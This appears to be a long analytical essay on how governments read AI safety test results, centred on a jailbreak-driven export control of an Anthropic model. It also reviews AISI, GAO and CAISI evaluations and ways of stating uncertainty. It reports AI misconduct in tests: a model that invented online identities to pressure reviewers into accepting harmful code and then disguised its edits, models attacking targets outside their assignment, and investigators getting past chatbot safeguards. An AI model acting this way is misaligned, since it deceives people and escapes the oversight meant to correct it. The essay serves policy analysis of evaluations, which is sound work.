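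Anthropic's launch post had warned that without safeguards the model could be misused to cause "serious damage". A busy official who remembered this and then heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards would naturally conclude that the model's dangerous capabilities were now available. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, argues that Anthropic can't claim both that its model is uniquely dangerous and that the jailbreak gives no meaningful advantage, at least not as a full account. The two claims are compatible, though, because a jailbreak can get past some safeguards without giving access to the most dangerous capabilities. But officials had to decide within a day whether those capabilities were still protected, and Anthropic was the main source telling them that they were.

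### The government's case

Sacks said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. In Sacks's account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort, and the government wanted Fable back on sale once Anthropic had repaired it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

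Whether Amodei refused matters because it changes how likely harm must be to justify a shutdown. Suppose that shutting the model down would cause a loss of 50 but fully prevent a possible loss of 2,000. If the alternative is to do nothing, the shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2.5%. Now suppose that Anthropic would repair the safeguards within two weeks and watch for misuse in the meantime, which would cause very little disruption and prevent four-fifths of the expected loss. A shutdown would then prevent only the remaining fifth, so the threshold rises to 12.5%. An official who believed that Anthropic had refused any repair should therefore have been willing to shut the model down at one-fifth the probability of harm.

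Anthropic didn't mention the request in its account of 30 June. It said it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. So the government's request was feasible, and Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong, although she was right that a fix would make defenders' work harder. This doesn't show that Anthropic could have done it on 12 June. A company that gets 90 minutes can only switch a model off or leave it on, and "declined to fix" may be an unfair description of declining to switch it off. The description would be fair if Amodei had rejected a repair over any timescale, as Sacks implied.

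The other five warnings are hard to weigh because nobody has said publicly which companies called or what they said. Officials had six independent pieces of evidence, counting Amazon's, if each company had found its own way past the safeguards. But if all five were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's result, that result was the only evidence, and officials might easily have mistaken the repetition for confirmation.

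It is also unclear who asked for the evidence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Politico's source as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The report would then be a response to a consultation, and there would be less reason to suspect that Amazon was damaging a company whose models compete with its own. Asking Amazon for feedback is still different from asking independent experts to validate the result, and Rasser wrote in late July that it remained unclear whether any third party had validated it.

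Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations and that it bans use of its products from within China. Neither point refutes the suspicion, since officials may keep intelligence from a company and determined users can get around national bans. If the suspicion was correct, officials no longer had to guess whether an adversary would try the jailbreak. They still had to know what the adversary could get from it, and if Anthropic's comparison is right, the group could have got the same from a Chinese model.

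CyberScoop reports a simpler argument, that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The argument is sound, but it concerns how easily others could find the bypass, not how much damage they could do with it.

Lutnick's letters reveal little about how he interpreted the finding. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that the first letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't identify any such use and restricted all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries.

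The second letter is more informative. According to the extracts in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated "diversion risks", Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place, and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement of 30 June, in which he referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen, as it would have if the new filter worked.

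Diversion, a standard term in export control, means that a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Officials had chosen to act under export control law, so they had to describe their reasons in its vocabulary, whatever those reasons were. The order's focus on foreigners likewise doesn't show that officials were unconcerned about American criminals, because export controls were the tool they had.

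### Did officials misread a narrow finding?

The best evidence for a misreading is how much the descriptions in the table above differ. Anyone who believed that the bypass had opened up the dangerous parts of Mythos, or had produced a working cyber weapon, believed something much worse than Moussouris or Anthropic found in the report. The process also made it easy for caveats to get lost. Researchers wrote a technical report, a chief executive described it to a cabinet secretary, and within a day another secretary had signed an order. Jassy and Bessent are not security specialists, and specialists had little time to correct them.

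But the caveat did reach the government. According to Nolan, Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Axios adds that Anthropic's staff told the administration the jailbreak was simple and other models could achieve the same. So officials had heard the two most important limits on the finding, probably before the letter went out. They may not have believed these limits, or may not have seen why they mattered.

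A researcher would test for misunderstanding by asking officials to restate the finding in their own words. The closest example on record is Sacks's phrase "cyber weapon", but it is a poor test of whether he understood the finding. He was defending a controversial decision in public, and people in that position choose strong words even when they know the details.

### Did they understand it and act on a low threshold?

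An official who accepted everything Anthropic said could not have justified the order by pointing to a huge possible loss, because removing Fable prevents almost none of the harm if attackers can do the same thing with other models. A low threshold for acting explains the order only if officials doubted the comparison with other models or feared that the bypass would lead to something worse.

On 12 June, officials could reasonably have doubted Anthropic's comparison, which came from the company with most to lose and without published figures. They could also reasonably have expected other safeguards to fail, since an easy bypass of one is some evidence that others will. An official also told Axios that the government didn't see other models as threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had compared what the bypass produced with a baseline, while the official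 was comparing what the whole model could do. Each comparison was right for a different question, and the two sides seem not to have engaged with each other's view of which question mattered.

The way the controls ended also fits this explanation better than a simple misreading. If officials had only thought the finding was worse than it was, they could have lifted the order once someone corrected them. Instead, they kept it on Fable until Anthropic had built a filter against the technique. Four days before lifting it, they let approved organisations have Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. That sequence makes sense if officials were worried about who could reach the model's full abilities. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that has made an embarrassing mistake may also wait for a concession before it retreats.

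Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

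Kessler's answer leaves it unclear when CAISI made its assessment. If CAISI assessed Amazon's finding before the order, it had less than a day to do so. If Kessler meant an earlier assessment of the whole model, it is hard to see why the government allowed the release on 9 June. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI may have formed that view only after the order. If it already held that view on 12 June, the officials either overruled their own experts or never asked them.

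### Did other disputes decide it?

Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. A federal judge ruled on 27 August that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model.

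This makes it more believable that the same administration would use a security finding against the same company three months later. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Sacks, who had also often clashed with the company, denied any connection.

The ruling doesn't cover the June order, and several facts count against revenge as the motive for it. The government had let the release go ahead without objection, although blocking it then would also have hurt Anthropic. The warning came from one of the company's investors. The controls lasted 18 days, and according to the court, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in August. Hegseth was pleased with the result, but he ran a different department, and his being pleased doesn't show that he had a part in the decision.

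There is better evidence for a different aim, gaining more say over new models. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use if they ignored the voluntary pathway in the president's June order. The letter that eased the controls also includes Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases. Officials who wanted more influence therefore gained some, whether or not they had planned it.

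The older dispute may also have affected the decision less directly. In the court case, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's hostility in the press. An official who felt that way would have discounted Anthropic's assurance that the bypass was narrow, and she had no such assurance from anyone else yet. She could have fully understood the caveat and still rejected it because it came from Anthropic. Some doubt was justified because any developer would play down such a finding, but a grudge over military contracts did not justify doubting a claim about software.

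The public evidence best fits the explanation that officials had been told the finding was narrow, but distrusted the company that told them and feared what might follow. Misreading the finding probably added to some officials' distrust and fear, but the evidence is too limited to determine whether it changed the decision.

### The documents that would settle it

Amazon's report would show whether the researchers claimed more than Moussouris described, and whether they tried the bypass on anything difficult. Notes of Jassy's call and the briefing that Lutnick read before he signed would show whether officials were told about the test conditions and the comparison with weaker models. Officials were misinformed if the briefing said that the bypass had exposed Mythos's unique capabilities and the report didn't, but not if the briefing described the finding accurately and then argued for acting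 anyway.

A dated CAISI assessment would test Kessler's account, and a log of Friday's calls would show what Anthropic was asked to do and how long it had. Internal messages mentioning the Pentagon dispute or Anthropic's politics would support the third explanation, as would evidence that officials did nothing after receiving a similar finding about another developer's comparable model. The intelligence behind the suspicion about China may stay classified for decades, but a minister's briefing might show whether anyone relied on it.

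Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for much of this information on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists their twelve questions, including which evaluations the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the government had first asked the developer to pause or repair the model. They asked for a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls.

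A court might have found out more about the government's reasons. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the company with less reason to continue the lawsuit. In the Pentagon case, a lawsuit forced the government to hand over its record, and its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

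## Other AI test results in official use, 2025 and 2026

The documents behind the Fable 5 order are mostly secret, but for several other AI tests, both the findings and officials' statements about them are public. Comparing the two shows which caveats the officials left out, although the officials may have known about those caveats and thought them unimportant.

### Three successes in ten attempts

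Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

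Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts and never finished. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get all three successes about one time in ten, so the completed attacks alone are weak evidence that it is better. The average number of steps strengthens the case, as does Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in breaking into single systems, which no model could complete before April 2025.

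AISI reported that it had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The result may also understate the model's ability, because AISI limited how much computing each attempt could use and expected the model to do better with more.

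On 15 April, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They left out the caveats about the 3 in 10 figure, the missing defenders and the network access, even though Liz Kendall was the technology secretary and her own department had done the test.

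The omission probably did little harm. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. AISI had also recommended basic precautions, such as regular updates and good access controls. The finding applies fairly directly to badly defended companies, which resemble the simulated network, and well-defended companies have already taken most of these steps. The ministers also wrote that "attackers go where defences are weakest", which fairly summarises what the test showed. The missing conditions would have mattered a great deal if the ministers had used the finding to justify banning the model.

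Kendall and Jarvis also wrote in the letter that, on AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They didn't explain what was doubling. The most likely measure is the length of task that a model can complete, judged by how long a person would need. It can't be a success rate, because 30% would pass 100% after two doublings. Task length grows eightfold in a year at the faster pace and a little less than threefold at the slower one. A company director could easily read the sentence to mean that models become eight times as dangerous in a year, but handling tasks eight times as long doesn't necessarily make them so.

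Six days later Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), she told them that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier ones. Her "incrementally" is close to the opposite of the ministers' "substantially", yet both letters attribute the judgement to AISI. AISI used neither word in its post, which reported "continued improvement" on the single exercises and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. Black may have been describing the exercises and the ministers the simulations. Or she may just have picked an odd word, since she calls the result a clear escalation in her next sentence.

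An operator who received both letters could reasonably have been confused about the size of the change, but would have known what to do, because Black also asked for standard security measures. Her letter links to AISI's post, which contains the caveats, but the experiments with the climate panel's wording suggest that few readers make much use of a separate explanation.

AISI had also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos later solved the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which supports the warning. A power company that remembered the failure but not the warning would have been wrongly reassured. Neither letter mentioned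 the failure, so the officials did not encourage that mistake.

### Actions nobody asked for

In August AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done things in tests that nobody had told them to do. In one case, described by TRT Haber, an Anthropic model with open internet access tried to get harmful code accepted on a code-sharing site. Human reviewers were blocking it, so it invented online identities and wrote to real people to win their approval. After someone questioned the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewers noticed and stopped it.

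Anthropic replied that the test settings did not reflect its standard models and that its normal safeguards were off. OpenAI also said the conditions did not represent everyday use. AISI had stressed that the events happened under very specific conditions, and that it routinely tests models with safeguards off and internet access. But it said the level of deception was unexpected.

The developers' reply should carry a lot of weight with an official who wants to know whether a customer's chatbot will start inventing identities, because the missing safeguards might have stopped the model early. It is less relevant to an official deciding how closely to supervise the developers' own testing, where safeguards are often reduced too. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's own models got onto the open internet earlier in the year and intruded on Hugging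 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Real people also received the messages in AISI's test, even though the safeguards were off.

AISI's next report, in September, gave rates for such behavior, which a single episode can't show. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software they already trust. All of these attacks took place in simulation.

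The comparison with the older model weakens the "unrepresentative conditions" reply. If AISI switched off the filters for both models, the missing filters can't explain why the newer one did this more than four times as often. The reply is still a good reason not to apply the 29.2% figure to the version customers use.

AISI, a government body, kept the caveat in its statements about the August tests. The public argument was mostly between AISI and the developers, and no minister seems to have explained how they understood either report. So we can't judge whether others in government took the caveat into account.

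### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability in the company's own safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level. It began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September.

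An official should normally give the September statement much more weight than the August one, because the September statement is a positive claim and the August one gave only a bound. But "Critical" describes what the model can do, and a customer would not get all of it. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

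The visible response came from OpenAI, which paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. American officials may also have designated Astra a "covered" model under the June executive order, but that process is classified and the public might never learn the reasons. No official appears to have explained publicly how the government interpreted either statement. This case can't be judged, and it would be unfair to assume that officials did nothing or misunderstood.

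### Covert tests for Congress

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to find out how people could use commercial AI to cause harm. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help with planning attacks. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 16 October but became public on 18 November.

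According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards on all four hindered the investigators at some point, but they got past them each time and obtained usable information from every chatbot in under 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

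GAO assessed whether the chatbots' information could help someone plan an attack, and did not claim that an attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, and that investigators did not test every instruction. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results should not be used to rank the chatbots.

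Hassan responded on the day of publication. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes her saying that a terrorist could go to an AI platform and within 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She said the threat was no longer theoretical and that, if Congress did not act, a major attack planned with AI was a question of "when — not if".

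The small number of trials is only a minor weakness. Four successes in four tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, but she wanted to know whether widely used chatbots could give this kind of help at all, and one success would have been enough to show that they could.

Her remark about the playbook omits the investigators' part in the work. A terrorist without their experience might have needed longer, or might not have noticed which answers were wrong. GAO had made the investigators' role easy to miss by writing of "the plans generated by AI" in its conclusion, although its description of the method shows that people assembled them.

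A bigger gap, which Anthropic objected to, is that GAO did not measure what a user could do without a chatbot. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO conceded that the details were "not novel" and that many of them were on the internet. It claimed instead that AI had cut the work from weeks or months to hours, and that chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. Yet it told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation, so "weeks or months" seems to be a judgement and not a test result. The estimate may well be right, since chatbots save time on many other research tasks, but GAO had no group of investigators doing the same job with a search engine.

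The baseline affects how much good a new law would do. If a determined attacker can get the same help from a search engine in a few more days, stronger chatbot safeguards would prevent only a small part of the expected loss. Hassan's immediate plan was to hold hearings, which are cheap and could examine this question, so she didn't need the answer first. She would need it before requiring expensive safety tests of every model.

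Hassan's phrase "when, not if" goes furthest beyond the finding. GAO called misuse of the technology "a growing risk" and gave no probability. The experiments on "can" showed that readers often mistake what can happen for what will happen, and Hassan may have done the same. But she was also trying to persuade Congress to pass a law and was about to become chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Her public statement left out the finding's limits, but that doesn't establish whether she had understood them.

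The developers also made partial claims. GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer that one company had sorted more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By its count, about a third received harmless answers, another third were refused, and the rest received answers less harmful than the investigators wanted. Walsh granted that this almost showed the safeguards working, but the investigators still got what they wanted. The share of prompts a chatbot refuses is a poor measure of protection against someone who keeps trying.

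OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through GPT-6 Astra and reported that the new model generally refused more and gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK points out that nobody had independently verified the result. The replay was also an easy test for the new model, because GAO's investigators changed their approach when a chatbot refused, and replayed requests can't adapt to new refusals.

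GAO withheld the prompts and the names attached to each result so that nobody could repeat the tests for real. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Walsh said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. Withholding these details made the findings harder for the companies to check. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce them and perhaps improve its safeguards. But GAO published the tests' main limits and the companies' objections, which are enough to show what Hassan left out.

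### The Commerce Department on DeepSeek

The US testing centre, then called CAISI, also used to publish its results. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), reports that the performance gap was largest for software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

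Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the centre, said in the same announcement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that its weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation compared American models with those of only one Chinese company, so it can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

"Trailing far behind" is more defensible. It fits the jailbreak results very well but the ability results less well, because the gap in ability was smaller outside software and cyber tasks. The jailbreak figure also needs to be quoted with its condition. It is very useful for judging how easily a company's DeepSeek-based product could be abused, but much less useful for judging the risk from a skilled attacker, who can download DeepSeek's models and remove the safeguards.

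Lutnick was promoting American products, so his wording is poor evidence of what he believed. His quotation omitted the limits, but the announcement included the test condition a few paragraphs away.

### Who can check an official's reading

| Test | Did the limits survive in official statements? | What outsiders can compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Lost in both letters, with little effect on the advice | AISI's published evaluation |
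| Unrequested actions | Kept by AISI in August; no minister's reading to judge | AISI's reports |
| GPT-6 Astra's Critical level | Cannot be judged | OpenAI's own account |
| GAO's chatbot tests | Lost in Hassan's statement | GAO's report, without the prompts |
| DeepSeek | Lost in Lutnick's quotation | CAISI's published evaluation |

In all three cases where officials clearly dropped caveats, the evaluators had published the limits of their tests. This doesn't show that publication causes officials to drop caveats, because outsiders can tell that a caveat is missing only if they can read the evaluators' text. A government that publishes nothing will therefore appear to have dropped no caveats.

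In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unnamed people said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, but the public no longer saw the results.

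Security concerns were probably only part of the reason for the halt. Some officials took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new models.

The halt was still in force in November, when AP described the staff's new informal reporting line to the White House. According to CNA, the three officials due to move there will report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. If these reports are right, Cairncross, who helped to stop the centre's publications, will supervise some of the people who write its findings. Outsiders would be unlikely to know if he changed a finding, though this is not evidence that he would.

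An unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

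The centre was never very independent. It already belonged to a department run by a political appointee, who used its DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. AISI is also part of a ministry, but others can check its reports because it publishes them. The centre's halt to publication therefore seems more damaging than its change of boss.

The argument for secrecy is about security. A columnist at Semafor wrote in August that the government's testing framework is mainly useful for learning early what new models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for both cyberattack and cyberdefence, and a government would want to keep it private. Criminals might also use published results to choose a model, and a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it.

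Critics usually object that governments don't approve medicines or test car safety in secret, and the same columnist accepts that this comparison has some force. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that decisions with such large public consequences should be explained in public. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because publishing a crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But Toh's point doesn't depend on the comparison, because if Congress can't see what the evaluators found, it has to take the administration's word that the finding justified the decision.

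Security is a strong reason to withhold prompts, attack methods and unrepaired flaws, but a much weaker reason to withhold caveats. AISI told the public that its network had no defenders, and GAO disclosed that its investigators had used their own experience. Neither statement seems likely to help an attacker. CAISI could often publish the number of runs, the test conditions and the comparison with older models, and keep the rest classified. Some results would still be too dangerous to release, such as a model's success against software that a real power station uses. For those, members of Congress with security clearances could compare the full assessment with the briefing that officials received.

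## Ways of writing findings that keep their limits, and how well they are tested

Publishing a finding's caveats helps only if readers take them in. Intelligence agencies and food scientists have long had written rules for communicating caveats, and AI researchers have recently proposed several more. Researchers have tested a few of these methods on readers, but most are only recommendations.

### Two official scales for probability words

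American intelligence agencies eventually adopted something like Sherman Kent's table. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for written analysis, has tied seven levels of probability to set phrases since 2015. The British equivalent, the probability yardstick, also has seven. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested how Dutch analysts and officer cadets read the phrases without a key, and the last column of the table shows the results.

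| Phrase | British yardstick | ICD 203 | Median Dutch reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | 1% to 5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely (US: very unlikely) | 10% to 20% | 5% to 20% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | 20% to 45% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% | not used | 60% |
| Roughly even chance | not used | 45% to 55% | 50% |
| Likely | 55% to 75% | 55% to 80% | 70% |
| Highly likely (US: very likely) | 80% to 90% | 80% to 95% | 85% |
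| Almost certain | 95% or more | 95% to 99% | 95% |

The American ranges cover every probability from 1% to 99%, but the British yardstick leaves gaps between its phrases, so an evaluator who thinks the chance of harm is 7% has no phrase for it.

ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the combination can be ambiguous. "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" could mean that the writer thinks an attack is unlikely but has thin evidence, or that the writer doubts it is unlikely. Two sentences remove the ambiguity: "An attack is unlikely. Our confidence in this is low, because nobody tested the model against defenders." Under the directive, analysts should also explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name developments that would change it.

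In one experiment, 924 people read statements that used the American scale. They did about twice as well when the numbers were in the text as when they had no guidance. The rule about confidence makes sense but needs separate evidence, because this experiment didn't test it.

### Words against pictures

Some intelligence organisations hope that pictures will work better than words. Dhami and colleagues gave 62 analysts and cadets three charts, each showing lines from 12 people to an insurgent group. The participants estimated the chance that each person belonged to the group. One chart had a probability phrase on each line, another varied the lines' darkness, and the third varied their thickness. Four lines on each chart appeared twice with different labels, to check whether participants answered consistently.

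| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the estimate when the intended probability rose by 10 points | 8.0 points | 7.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the same item | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |
| Same answer the second time | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words did significantly better than thickness on the first and last measures, but no other difference was significant. Every format did badly on the second measure, with the highest and lowest readings of the same line more than 50 points apart.

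The first row also overstates how well participants understood the pictures. The researchers accepted either direction as correct because they had not told participants whether a darker line meant a higher probability. About a fifth of the participants took darker to mean less likely. An official who read a real chart that way would think the most dangerous model was the safest, so any such chart needs a key.

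Readers may overestimate a small risk when it is described as a "remote chance". Participants' median interpretation of the phrase was 30%, the same as for "unlikely" and three times as high as for "highly unlikely". These participants were not native English speakers, but Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which British and Canadian analysts also took the phrase to mean too high a probability. They also recommend that Britain stop using "realistic possibility", which the head of one Canadian intelligence unit had already banned.

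The study included no policymakers. None of its charts used numbers, so it can't show whether a picture is better than a number such as "2%". Dhami and colleagues suggest printing probability words in varying darkness and thickness. They didn't test this, and an earlier study they cite found that combining words with visual cues wasn't particularly helpful.

### One assessment for three audiences

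The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, published guidance on communicating uncertainty in 2019. The guidance divides readers into entry, informed and technical levels. Scientists write for the technical readers, and the authority's communicators write for the other two. An AI institute that worked this way would write the minister's version itself, so nobody else would have to shorten the technical report. The institute would have to keep the versions consistent, since an official who found two different numbers might trust neither.

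EFSA's probability scale has nine levels and more detail at the low end, where many safety findings belong. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 10%, "extremely unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and "almost impossible" means less than 1%. The British term "remote chance" covers both 4% and 0.4%, so a reader can't tell from it whether a risk is above or below a 1% threshold. But readers of climate reports took "very unlikely" to mean about 33%, so "extremely unlikely" probably needs a number beside it too.

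The authority based its advice on published research and two studies of its own, and used its own judgement where evidence was missing. That makes the advice better grounded than most guidance, but those sources don't show whether officials who receive the entry-level version make better decisions.

### Checklists for AI tests

AI developers don't have an agreed format for reporting tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It is a checklist of about two dozen questions for the reports that developers publish with new models. A report should give the number of runs and the uncertainty, say which safeguards were active, and compare the model with people or explain why that isn't feasible. It should also say how long evaluators had to interpret the results before release,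 and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant, a question that might have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board in 1951.

The invented finding would do well on runs, safeguards and comparisons. It concerns hacking, which the standard wasn't written for, but McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. The finding would do badly on another question, because the evaluators didn't state in advance which result would have shown that the model was dangerous. If they had written beforehand that they would worry about 10 successes in 20 runs, or about any success that the older model couldn't match, an official would find 4 in 20 much easier to interpret.

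STREAM also has a sensible way to handle dangerous details. Developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish that body's statement about them.

But the checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could answer every question well about a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. Experts can judge whether a checklist covers the right facts, but their approval doesn't show that a minister's adviser would understand the answers.

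*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) relies less on developers to fill in forms. Its system collects published results and automatically flags missing test settings, incomplete documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that aren't comparable. It can display the same evidence in separate versions for researchers and policy readers.

It also traces a score to the exact test. The score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in one set of 500 mathematics problems, not on mathematics in general.

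The system covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 98% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results diverged by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The range "6% to 44%" leaves out this source of uncertainty because it covers only chance variation within one test. A second laboratory using different software might get a success rate outside that range.

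Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they needed, but people can like a display and still misread it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, recommends that usability studies with the intended readers guide future formats. Its sample forms print "N.A." wherever they have no result, including in every safety field on the form for the model Qwen3-4B-Base. Marking missing results should help readers who, like the receivers in Jin and colleagues' game, aren't sceptical enough about missing information. It would help more if the forms distinguished tests that nobody ran from tests whose results the developer didn't publish.

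### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the Fable 5 dispute, officials and Anthropic had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version with four criteria in July 2026.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
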